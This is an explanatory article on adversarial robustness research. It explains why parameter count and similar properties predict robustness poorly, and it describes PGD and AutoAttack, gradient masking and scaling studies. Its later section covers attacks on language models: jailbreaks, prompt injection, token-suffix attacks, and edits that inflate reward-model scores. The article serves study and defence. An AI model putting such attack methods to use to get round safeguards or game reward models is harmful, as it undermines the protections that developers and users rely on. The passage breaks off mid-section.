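# Why parameter count, decision-boundary curvature and loss-surface flatness fail as general predictors of adversarial robustness

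## What is adversarial robustness, and why predict it instead of testing it?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". A classifier can label nearly every ordinary photograph correctly and still fail on almost all of them after an attacker changes the pixels by amounts a person would barely notice. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the model get it wrong.

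The usual way to measure a model's robustness is to attack it and count the failures. Good attacks take a lot of computing time, and weak ones make the model look more robust than it is. Researchers have therefore looked for a proxy, a property of the trained model that would reveal its robustness without an attack. In *Complexity Matters*, Khachaturov and Mullins (2024) write that such a proxy would help with choosing between models, developing training methods and anticipating trends, but they concede that nobody has yet found one that works.

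### Perturbation limits and robust accuracy

Researchers define "small" with a perturbation limit, written ε, because an attacker with no limit could replace the cat with a truck. In the most common setting, a limit in the ℓ∞ norm, each pixel value may change by at most ε, regardless of the others. Digital images store each colour of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale this range to run from 0 to 1. A limit of ε = 8/255 lets the attacker move each value up or down by 8 levels, about 3% of the range, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. CIFAR-10, the dataset used for most results in this field, consists of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes. Each image is a list of 3,072 numbers, and the attacker may change all of them at once.

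*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier as dividing the space of all possible inputs into regions, each with one label. The decision boundary is the surface where regions with different labels meet, and an adversarial perturbation is a short step that carries an image across it. An attack can look for the shortest such step, or for the most damaging step within a fixed ε. For most networks in practical use, random noise changes the label only when its variance is very large. The boundary is therefore far from a typical image in most directions and very close in a few, and an attack searches for those few.

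Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation limit. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack limited to 8/255 then succeeds on 350 of those 900. The model's "clean" accuracy, measured without an attack, is 90%, and its robust accuracy is 55%. If the model labels 80% of its training images correctly under the same attack, its robust generalization gap is 25 percentage points, the difference between its robust accuracy on the training images and on the test images.

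Real gaps can be far larger. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues trained models with gaps from 0 to 70 points. Some withstood the attack on every training image, but none exceeded 65% robust accuracy on the test set. But a smaller gap doesn't always mean a more robust model. A model with 45% robust accuracy on training data and 43% on test data has a gap of 2 points, and it is less robust than the model with the gap of 25. Several proxies in the literature have predicted the gap, so they may not predict robustness.

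### How an attack works

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It relies on the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is for the correct label, and on the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which a change of the input would raise the loss fastest. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a random point within the limit around the original image and then repeat one update:

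x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign(∇L) ]

Here x(t) is the image after t steps, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and α is the step size. Taking the sign moves every pixel value by the full α, up or down, whichever raises the loss. The projection Π returns any value outside the permitted range to the nearest edge of that range. With a step of 2 levels and a limit of 8, a pixel that starts at 100 and keeps moving up reaches 108 after four steps. A fifth step takes it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108.

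The result of a robustness test depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. The same network's accuracy fell to 56.1% under a single large gradient step, to 50.0% under seven PGD steps and to 45.8% under twenty.

This dependence explains why the field settled on a common test. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. A third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The last, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

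### Training against attacks

Adversarial training is training on adversarial examples generated during training. Mądry and colleagues formulated it as finding the weights that minimise the average, over all images, of the largest loss that any permitted perturbation can produce. PGD approximates that largest loss for each image, and ordinary training then proceeds on the perturbed images. With seven PGD steps per image, each update takes roughly eight forward and backward passes instead of one. TRADES, a later variant, trains on the clean images and adds a penalty when the model's predictions differ between a clean image and its perturbed copy. MART gives extra weight to images that the model already misclassifies, and widens the margin between the probability of the correct class and that of its nearest rival.

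Many of the resulting models are in RobustBench (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard and library that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. An ordinarily trained network on its CIFAR-10 list has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0% at 8/255. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counts 186 adversarially trained models in RobustBench across four tracks, the newest from 2024. The most robust of these on CIFAR-10 has a robust accuracy of 75.28% at the same limit. Its clean accuracy is 93.6%, which is 5.9 points below the best clean accuracy of any model trained without regard to attacks.

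RobustBench is the obvious place to test a proxy, because anyone can download the models and their robust accuracy is already recorded. But the models are not a neutral sample, because people submitted them for their robustness, and when Croce and colleagues described the library, every downloadable model was a variant of the residual network. Later entries include newer convolutional designs and vision transformers, but a proxy that does well on the collection has still been tested on less variety than a count of 186 models suggests.

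### What testing costs

One PGD step on one image takes a forward pass (running the image through the network to obtain the loss) and a backward pass (working back through the network to obtain the gradient). The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so ten steps on each take about 100,000 forward passes and as many backward passes. Measuring clean accuracy takes only 10,000 forward passes. Restarting the attack from several random points multiplies the number of passes by the number of starting points. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with a test set of the same size, Mądry and colleagues' hardest test used 100 steps and 20 restarts, which comes to 20 million passes of each kind if run on every image.

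AutoAttack requires even more computation. Its gradient-based attacks run for 100 iterations each, and two of them repeat the run for nine different wrong labels. An image that withstands every attack therefore requires 1,900 gradient steps, followed by 5,000 queries from Square Attack. For a model with 60% robust accuracy, the 6,000 surviving test images alone account for 11.4 million gradient steps. Croce and colleagues timed the test at 11.8 hours on one Tesla V100 graphics card for a mid-sized network with 62.8% robust accuracy. AutoAttack drops an image as soon as one attack succeeds, so the test takes longer on more robust models, which are the ones people most want to evaluate.

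Testing a single finished classifier of this size takes half a day on one card, which is manageable. Testing 1,300 such networks at that rate would take about 21 months on the same card. Kim and colleagues compared that many, and they give the amount of computation AutoAttack requires as one reason for using ten-step PGD instead. Computing time is also a problem when the test is repeated during training or run on far larger models.

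### Why an attack can mislead

The other reason for wanting a proxy is that a failed attack doesn't prove robustness. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists for that image, but when an attack fails, a better search might still find one. Robust accuracy under any attack is thus an upper bound on true robust accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Croce and colleagues note that computing the true figure exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in general.

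Certified methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving, for some images, that no adversarial example exists. Occasionally this bound nearly meets the upper bound from attacks. One MNIST model in Croce and Hein's survey was proven to have a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true figure lies between the two. The model's designers had trained it with the proof in mind. Without such training, certified bounds often fall far below the true robust accuracy.

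The upper bound can be badly wrong when gradients carry no useful information, which is called gradient masking. PGD follows the gradient, so it cannot make progress where the gradient is zero, and the model looks robust when it isn't. Croce and Hein show that merely rescaling a classifier's logits, the raw scores it computes for each class and turns into probabilities, can cause this. Suppose there are two classes with logits 4 and 2, which give the correct class a probability of 0.88. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change the model's decision on any input, so its adversarial examples stay the same. But the logits now differ by 200, and the probability of the wrong class is so small that the computer stores it as zero in single precision. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss then becomes zero too.

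Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model in this state. PGD barely reduced its accuracy until they divided the logits by a constant, which changed none of the model's decisions but made the attack work. In their main table, the model's accuracy is 79.67% under a PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss and 40.22% under the full AutoAttack. Across 49 models from published defences, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was more than 10 points below the figure in the original paper for 13 models, and more than 30 points below for 8.

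AutoAttack can overestimate robustness too. One model had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, and Croce and colleagues then got it down to 7.4% just by giving Square Attack 30 restarts instead of one. They suspected an overestimate because Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, had reduced accuracy over 10 points further than the gradient-based attacks, despite having less information. They have since added a warning for this pattern to the software.

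All this both motivates and complicates the search for a proxy. Researchers judge a proxy by comparing it with attack results, but when the two disagree about a model, the attack results may be wrong.

### What a proxy would have to do

Three candidates have drawn the most attention:

- **Parameter count** is the number of adjustable weights in the network, and the hope was that a larger network has the capacity to fit adversarial examples as well as ordinary images.
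- **Boundary curvature** is how sharply the surface between two predicted classes bends in input space, and a surface that bends sharply may come close to an image from a direction where a flatter one would stay away.
- **Flatness** is how little the loss changes when one perturbs the model's weights (not its inputs, for which some authors use the same word), and it attracted interest because of a long-standing association between flat loss surfaces and good performance on new data.

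Researchers can use properties like these in several ways, which the literature does not always distinguish. They can use a property as a predictor, measuring it on trained models and expecting the most robust ones to have the best values. They can also use it as a training target, pushing it up or down during training, which succeeds if the resulting model is more robust than the same model trained without the push. Success as a training target is only weak evidence that a property is a good predictor, because adding a penalty to the loss changes many things about a network at once, and the property may track robustness only among models trained with that penalty.

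The remaining role is as a guarantee, where a theorem uses the property's value to prove something about every permitted perturbation. Suppose the correct class leads its nearest rival by 2 points of raw score, and one can prove that no perturbation within the limit changes that lead by more than 1. Then no attack within the limit, known or unknown, can change the label. But a valid guarantee can still be useless for ranking models, since a loose bound may give both a robust model and a fragile one a safe radius near zero.

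A general predictor has to meet a higher standard than any single experiment usually imposes. It should rank models correctly when they differ in architecture, dataset and training method, because a score that works only for similar models is of little use to someone choosing between very different ones. It should also take less computation than the attacks it replaces. This is harder than it sounds, since Kim and colleagues point out that two of the measures they list, boundary thickness and the local Lipschitz constant, use the PGD attack in their calculation.

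Last, the score should not change if robustness stays the same. The simplest check is to multiply the logits by 100. This can change the loss on each image, along with its slope and curvature, but it doesn't change any predicted label or adversarial example. If the score changes, it depends on something besides robustness, and a developer could improve it without making the model any safer.

### Scoring a ranking with Kendall's τ

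To say how well a proxy ranks models, Kim and colleagues use Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). It looks at every pair of models and asks whether the proxy puts the two in the same order as the quantity of interest. Take four invented models:

| Model | Robust accuracy | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0.2 |
| B | 40% | 0.5 |
| C | 50% | 0.4 |
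| D | 60% | 0.9 |

Four models make six pairs. The proxy orders five of them correctly and one, B and C, incorrectly. Kendall's τ is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total, which here is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. If model D's score were 0.1 instead of 0.9, its three pairs would all be in the wrong order, and τ would drop to (2 − 4) / 6, or about −0.33.

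Kim and colleagues correlate their measures with the robust generalization gap, where a high value is bad, so a positive τ in their results means that models with more of the property have larger gaps. Because τ depends only on the order of the models, ranking a pair at 50.1% and 50.2% in the wrong order lowers it as much as misranking a pair at 10% and 60%.

A very crude proxy can also achieve a respectable τ. In a large pool made up half of ordinary models and half of adversarially trained ones, about half of all pairs mix the two groups. A score that only separated the groups, and ordered the models within each group at random, would order the mixed pairs correctly and about half of the other pairs correctly, for a τ of about 0.5.

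## Are image classifiers with more parameters more robust?

Among image classifiers with the same architecture and training method, those with more parameters are often more robust. Parameter count is a poor guide across different training methods, because training can greatly change a model's robustness without changing its size. For example, adversarial training can raise a network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about zero to above 50%. Researchers still had good reasons to look at size, including a theorem.

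### The capacity argument

Mądry and colleagues argued that a robust classifier needs more capacity than an ordinary one, where capacity is the range of functions that a network can represent. An ordinary classifier has to put each training image on the correct side of the decision boundary, while a robust classifier has to do the same for every permitted perturbation of that image. If the perturbations are limited in the ℓ∞ norm, they fill a small box around the image. A fairly simple boundary may separate the images, but one that avoids all the boxes has to be more complicated, and a small network may be unable to represent it.

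Mądry and colleagues' experiments on MNIST fit this argument. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) read off one of the plots that robust accuracy jumps from roughly 10%, which is chance level for ten digits, to roughly 90% at around 200,000 parameters. It then climbs slowly to about 95% at about 3 million. Mądry and colleagues also found that widening their CIFAR-10 network tenfold raised both its clean and robust accuracy.

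### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke turned the intuition into a theorem about smoothness. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two inputs. A small constant means that no small perturbation can change the output much. For a model f with p parameters that closely fits n training examples with d input dimensions each, the law is

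Lip(f) ≳ √(nd/p)

The symbol ≳ means "at least, up to constants and logarithmic factors". The bound also shrinks if the model fits the data less closely. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The model's output changes smoothly as its parameters change, and the parameters are not astronomically large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any slowly changing function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions.
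- The labels contain some noise, and the model's squared error on the training data is below the noise level. A model can only achieve this by memorising part of the noise.

In outline, the proof considers one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L and labels that are each +1 or −1 at random. Isoperimetry prevents the function from being near +1 on a sizeable share of inputs and near −1 on another sizeable share, so one of these two sets has probability at most about exp(−d/L²). The function can fit the labels only if roughly half of the examples fall in that unlikely set, so the chance of fitting all n is at most about exp(−nd/L²).

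For a collection of N functions, the chance that at least one fits is at most N times the chance for a single function. A family with p parameters behaves roughly like a collection of N = exp(p) functions, so the bound becomes exp(p − nd/L²). This is negligible unless p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law, L ≳ √(nd/p).

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images with d = 3,072 numbers each, so nd is about 154 million. If we ignore the constants, a network with 50,000 parameters has a Lipschitz constant of at least √3,072, or about 55. The lower bound falls to about 10 with 1.5 million parameters and to 1 with 154 million. In the theorem's units, typical inputs lie about 1 apart and labels run from −1 to 1. A Lipschitz constant of 55 lets the output cross that range within a distance of 0.036, while a constant of 1 requires a distance of 2. So about n parameters are enough to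 fit the data, but fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many.

Bubeck and Sellke compared this requirement with real networks, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". Real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count allows, so they replaced d with a guess at the effective dimension. For MNIST, a value between 15 and 150 gives a requirement of 1 to 10 million parameters, which overlaps with the range where Mądry and colleagues' networks became robust. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs at much higher resolution, their estimate was 10 to 100 billion. At the time, networks trained for robustness on ImageNet had 0.1 to 1 billion parameters, and Bubeck and Sellke suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because networks were too small.

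### Necessary for smooth fitting, insufficient for robustness

The law is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. More parameters lower that bound, which makes a smooth fit possible, but the theorem doesn't imply that training will find one. Bubeck and Sellke show that a smooth fit exists at about nd parameters by constructing one from a smooth bump centred on each training example. There is no particular reason to expect gradient descent on an ordinary loss to produce anything similar.

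Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, cites a theoretical result by Bombari and colleagues. In their setting, random-feature models, which train only the last layer on top of fixed random layers, stay non-robust however many parameters they have. Another type of model in the same work does meet the universal law once its parameter count p exceeds nd, the number of training examples times the input dimension.

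The numbers above also depend on the law's assumptions and constants. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the requirement of isoperimetry, and by Peter's account the bound then becomes √(n/p), without the factor d. For CIFAR-10, this bound reaches 1 at 50,000 parameters instead of 154 million. Peter's own version of the original law includes explicit constants, which he did not try to optimise, and one of them divides the bound by 512. This reduces the 55 in the example to 0.11 at most, which is too small to rule anything out. The law is therefore much more useful for describing how smoothness can scale with size than for judging whether a particular network is big enough.

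A classifier's Lipschitz constant also does not determine its robust accuracy. The law concerns squared error and Euclidean distance, whereas the usual tests count wrong labels under an ℓ∞ limit. Multiplying a classifier's logits by 100 multiplies its Lipschitz constant by 100 but does not change its adversarial examples. Peter mentions a counterpart for classifiers by von Berg and colleagues (2026), which bounds the average distance from an input to the decision boundary by a quantity proportional to p/(n√d), where p is the logarithm of the number of functions in the family. This distance is more relevant to an attacker, but the bound is again an upper limit on how robust a model can be.

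Bubeck and Sellke note that their theorem does not apply if a developer stops training before the model fits the noise, and they cite experiments in which early stopping improved robustness.

### What happens when researchers scale up

In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues adversarially trained 320 models on CIFAR-10, using more than ten thousand GPU hours. All were WideResNets, residual networks whose names give their depth and a width multiplier. The smallest, WideResNet-28-10, has 36 million parameters and the largest, WideResNet-70-16, has 266 million. They also varied the loss function, the activation function, the number of attack steps during training, the length of training, and whether the training data included a million synthetic images.

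They then divided the range of training compute into 19 bins, took the best AutoAttack accuracy in each, and fitted a power law:

accuracy = 50.86 × compute^0.01

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023. A model at 60% would rise to 61.4%. Going from 60% to 70% would take about 5 million times the compute. However, the exponent is rounded to a single digit, and a value of 0.015 would reduce this to about 29,000 times. Electricity use grew almost in proportion to compute.

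The best of the 320 models reached 60.14%. The largest networks had more than the 154 million parameters that the law of robustness requires for the original CIFAR-10 data, even when every pixel value counts as a dimension, but this did not make them robust.

In the same experiments, Debenedetti and colleagues fitted a regression model to 70% of their runs, using only the parameter count and training settings, and it predicted the AutoAttack accuracy of the remaining runs well. The most useful inputs were synthetic data, the loss function and parameter count. But every run used the same dataset, type of network and code, and the code turned out to matter. When they followed a published recipe for a WideResNet-70-16, they got 59.92% instead of the reported 63.58%. On their own curve, a hundredfold increase in compute would not make up that difference. They also trained each configuration only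 once, so there are no confidence intervals.

The curve looks too pessimistic as a forecast, because it comes from runs with at most a million synthetic images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, let the data grow along with the network. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. For data of a given quality, one of their fits has the form

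loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the remaining letters are constants that they estimated from the runs. A larger network reduces only the first term. If the second term dominates, adding parameters achieves almost nothing. For good synthetic data, the fit recommends increasing N and D at about the same rate, so that a hundredfold increase in compute pays for roughly ten times the parameters and ten times the images.

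By this standard, the previous record model, a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million parameters and an AutoAttack accuracy of 70.69%, was too large for its training compute. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train a WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million parameters on more images, and it reached 71.59%. Ranking the two models by parameter count would therefore put them in the wrong order. The fits also imply that a model half the optimal size can reach the same loss with about 10% more training compute, so two models can be equally robust even if one has twice as many parameters.

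Their best model, a WideResNet-94-16 trained on 500 million samples, reached 73.71%. It has about 365 million parameters, if each extra layer adds as many as it does between depths 70 and 82. The highest CIFAR-10 figure in Bunzel's 2026 count of RobustBench models is 75.28%, only slightly better. Large networks hold the top places, but they were trained on hundreds of times more data than Debenedetti and colleagues used.

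The fits level off near 90%, so even unlimited scaling would not reach 100% on this test. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics cards. Part of the remaining error comes from the test itself. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best model got wrong. From their answers, the team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or had turned it into something else. The study was small and its human raters came from the research team, but it suggests that not every failure under AutoAttack should count as a defect of the model.

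### Width and depth

Networks with the same number of parameters can differ in width and depth. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) examined width separately in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, using 34-layer WideResNets on CIFAR-10. They split robustness into two requirements. The model has to classify the clean image correctly, and its predicted label, right or wrong, has to stay the same under attack. They call the share of images that meet the second requirement perturbation stability.

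TRADES, the variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the model's predictions, has a setting λ that controls the weight of the penalty. Researchers had usually chosen λ on a small network and reused it on large ones. Wu and colleagues' results under a 20-step PGD attack show what this does:

| Width | λ | Clean accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% |
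| 5 | 6 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% |
| 1 | 9 (best) | 73.78% | 71.92% | 48.01% |
| 5 | 12 (best) | 81.59% | 72.00% | 55.61% |
| 10 | 18 (best) | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% |

With the training setting λ fixed at 6, wider networks are more accurate but less stable. Going from width 5 to width 10 roughly quadruples the number of parameters, because each layer's weights connect twice as many inputs to twice as many outputs, but it doesn't improve robust accuracy. With the best λ for each width, the widest network is ahead by 0.8 points. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where width 10 was slightly behind width 5 at λ = 6 and 1.6 points ahead at λ = 18. So which of two networks of different sizes is more robust can depend on a training setting that the parameter count doesn't reflect.

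This is compatible with the law of robustness, in which larger networks can be smoother. The law is about the smoothest fit that a network of a given size can represent, while Wu and colleagues studied the fits that training finds. To explain their result, they prove that in fully connected networks whose weights stay close to their initial values, the slope of the loss with respect to the input is at most of order √(mH), where m is the width and H the depth. This upper limit doesn't prove that wider networks have steeper slopes, but Wu and colleagues did measure steeper slopes in wider WideResNets during training.

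The formula also shows why width and depth need separate treatment. Such a network has about m²H parameters, so doubling the width or quadrupling the depth roughly quadruples the parameter count. But doubling the width raises the limit on the slope by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, while quadrupling the depth doubles it.

Bartoldson and colleagues' 79-million-parameter model was deeper and narrower than the previous record holder, which it beat. But they also changed the amount of training data, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement, if any, came from the model's shape.

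### The strongest evidence for size

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, found a much larger benefit. They tested 36 pretrained models on ImageNet, with between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters. The collection includes convolutional networks and transformers, trained with labels, with captions or without either. Their measure is the attack success rate, the share of initially correct images that a model gets wrong after the change. The fit for model size is

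attack success rate (%) = −13.39 × log10(parameters) + 141.18

Each tenfold increase in parameters lowers the predicted rate by 13.39 percentage points. The formula gives 42.0% for a network the size of ResNet-50, which has 25.6 million parameters, and 28.6% for one ten times as large.

Larger models usually get more training data, but this does not fully explain the benefit of size. Zimmerli and colleagues measured the correlation between model size and data volume at 0.59 and fitted a formula with both variables. Ten times the parameters lowered the rate by 12.5 points, compared with 0.5 for ten times the images. The benefit also holds across a wider variety of architectures than any of the CIFAR-10 studies cover.

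What they averaged, however, is quite different from robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The rate is the mean over six groups of image changes:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- two kinds of semi-transparent geometric patterns laid over the image
- objects cut out and pasted onto artificial backgrounds
- ImageNet-C, a standard set of corruptions such as noise, blur and simulated weather
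- ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sketches and other artistic renditions

These test how a model copes with unusual images, which matters in practice, but none of them uses the model's gradients or searches for the change that would hurt a particular model most. A model can do well on them and still have an adversarial example very close to every photograph, in one of the few directions where the decision boundary is near. Zimmerli and colleagues propose testing gradient-based attacks next. All 36 models had non-adversarial training, and on CIFAR-10 a network trained that way has a robust accuracy of 0.0%. If AutoAttack also reduced these models to 0.0%, they would have no differences in robust accuracy for size to explain.

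The fit leaves a lot unexplained even on its own measure. It predicts a rate of 19.9% for DINOv2-G, a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained without labels on carefully selected images, but the measured rate is 10.3%. Four CLIP models, which are trained to match images with captions, share an architecture with 427.6 million parameters and differ only in their training. Their rates are 27.1%, 24.3%, 24.0% and 18.5%, a spread of 8.6 points. According to the fit, a model's size would have to more than quadruple to change its rate that much.

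### Separating size from accuracy

Larger models also tend to be more accurate, so an apparent effect of size may really be an effect of accuracy. Kirupakaran (2026), in *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*, checked for this same statistical problem in a study of robustness to image shrinking rather than to adversarial attacks. The study recorded the smallest image scale at which each of 20 pretrained ImageNet classifiers, with 3.5 to 88.6 million parameters, kept a set fraction of its original accuracy.

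The logarithm of parameter count alone explained 37.3% of the variation in robustness between models (R² = 0.373), while clean accuracy alone explained 79.2%. Using both together explained 79.3%, and the coefficient for parameter count was then statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Size may still have an effect. If extra parameters make a model more accurate, and greater accuracy makes it more tolerant of small images, then controlling for accuracy hides a real contribution from size. This hardly matters for prediction, because clean accuracy is nearly as easy to obtain as a parameter count and carries almost all of the information. The study is a single-author preprint with only 20 models. It also describes models with positive residuals as unusually tolerant, although by its own definition a positive residual means that a model needs larger images than expected. This error doesn't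 affect the comparison of R² values.

Wu and colleagues' table shows a similar pattern under actual attacks. At the best λ for each width, stability stays between 71.92% and 72.04%. Clean accuracy rises with width, from 73.78% to 82.21%, and so does robust accuracy. The wider networks are more robust because they classify more clean images correctly, while attacks change their predictions about as often as those of narrower networks.

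Clean accuracy can't replace parameter count as a proxy for robustness, because it fails when the training method varies. The ordinarily trained network on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%, while Bartoldson and colleagues' best model has 93.68% and 73.71%. Parameter count has the same weakness, since it can help to order models within a family but not between families. Across the more than 1,300 networks that Kim and colleagues compared, its Kendall's τ with the robust generalization gap is close to zero.

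## Are larger language models harder to attack?

Larger language models are often harder to attack than smaller ones from the same family, but there are many exceptions, and family and training method usually matter more than size. Language models vary far more in size than image classifiers do. The largest model in the main study of this question has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the smallest, compared with a factor of about 50 in the scaling experiments on CIFAR-10.

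### Attack success and the attacker's budget

An attacker can change a pixel value by a small amount, such as 3%, but can't do the same to a word. Studies of text models therefore limit which part of the text the attacker may change, for example ten tokens at the end, and how long the attacker may search. In a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into a web page or document that the model will read. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Some attackers write these texts by hand, while others use a program that tries many token sequences and keeps the best ones.

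The usual measure is again the attack success rate. It counts only inputs that the model handled correctly before the attack, so that a lack of ability isn't mistaken for a lack of robustness. For a harmful request, the correct response is a refusal, and researchers often use another language model to judge whether the attacked model complied.

Success rates rise with the attacker's computing budget. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, fitted this rise with a formula equivalent to

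p / (1 − p) = c × κ^a

where p is the attack success rate, κ is the attacker's compute, and c and a are constants for each model. Suppose a small model has c = 0.25 and a = 0.5, while a large one has c = 0.05 and a = 1:

| Attacker's budget (κ) | Success against small model | Success against large model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 25 | 56% | 56% |
| 100 | 71% | 83% |

A study with a budget of 1 would conclude that larger models are harder to attack. With a budget of 25, it would find that size makes no difference, and with a budget of 100, it would find that larger models are easier to attack.

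The numbers above are invented, but real results can depend just as strongly on the attack's search budget. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked two versions of a model that finds passages relevant to a search query. With a small budget, the attack succeeded 72% of the time against the ordinary version and 9% against the adversarially trained one. With a larger budget, the rates were 99.7% and 78%.

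The unit used to measure the attacker's budget matters too, because each attack step means running the model, and larger models take more compute to run. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Success rates were similar across sizes, but breaching the larger models took up to 20 times as much compute. Running 7 billion parameters takes about 14 times as much compute as running 0.5 billion, so much of the difference may come from the extra compute each attempt needs.

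Howe and colleagues dealt with this by dividing the attacker's compute by the compute used for pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. If all models train on the same amount of text, both quantities are proportional to the number of parameters, so the parameter count cancels out. The same fraction of pretraining compute then allows the same number of attack steps at every model size.

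### Size without adversarial training

Howe and colleagues tested two model families. Pythia is a research family whose members share an architecture and a training dataset, and the versions in the study had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 is a more capable family, which they tested from 0.5 to 14 billion. They turned the models into classifiers and trained them on up to six tasks:

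- recognising spam
- judging whether a film review is positive
- choosing the more helpful of two conversations
- choosing the more harmless of two conversations
- checking whether two passwords match
- deciding which of two words is longer

Even the smallest Pythia model was about 98% accurate on spam, so the study could compare models of very different sizes on a task they could all do.

All the attacks added a short string of tokens to the text, chosen at random, by a search using the model's gradients, or by a search without gradients. On film reviews, the gradient-guided attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no apparent difference when the task was comparing word lengths. Among the Qwen2.5 classifiers,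 larger size gave some protection on film reviews and harmlessness, none on spam, and no clear benefit on helpfulness.

Howe and colleagues found that robustness improved steadily with size only on a test of harmful requests, where they used versions of Qwen2.5 that had already undergone safety training. They suspect that larger models learn more from each safety example. The trend may therefore come from a combination of size and training, since size alone did not produce it in the classifiers.

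### Size with adversarial training

Howe and colleagues adversarially trained the classifiers. In each round they attacked 200 examples, added the results to a growing pool, and trained on 1,000 examples from the pool and clean data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size.

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more compute in total because each round required more. Large and small models improved at similar rates, so a large model that started with an advantage kept it but didn't extend it.

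A little adversarial training can affect robustness more than a large difference in model size. An attack that used 0.0001% of the pretraining compute succeeded about half the time against the Pythia spam classifiers. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pretraining compute, the attack succeeded less than 10% of the time, with no change in any model's parameter count.

Size did help when the attacker moved the attack string slightly. Howe and colleagues trained models against strings at the end of the text, then tested them with strings inserted 90% of the way through. Larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, the training did not reliably protect models of any size.

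In the same study, doubling the compute for adversarial training at a fixed model size less than doubled the compute an attacker needed for a 2% success rate. If the compute needed for the attack grew with the square root of the training compute, for example, doubling the training compute would raise it by only 41%. An attacker who also doubled their compute would then succeed more often.

This advantage for the attacker shrank as models grew, so Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually take less compute than attack, though this extrapolates beyond the models they tested. They also compare the compute needed to attack a single input with the compute needed for training, which the developer does once per model, so equal amounts would not mean that the two sides were evenly matched in practice.

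### A middle-sized model that was hardest to fool

Tamber and colleagues found that larger reward models were not consistently harder to attack. Reward models score a chatbot's responses, and developers use those scores to train the chatbot. The researchers tested three models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which as far as they know had no adversarial training. In most of the attacks, they edited a bad response until it scored higher than a good one. In the last attack, they inserted an irrelevant sentence into a good response and counted any increase in its score as a success.

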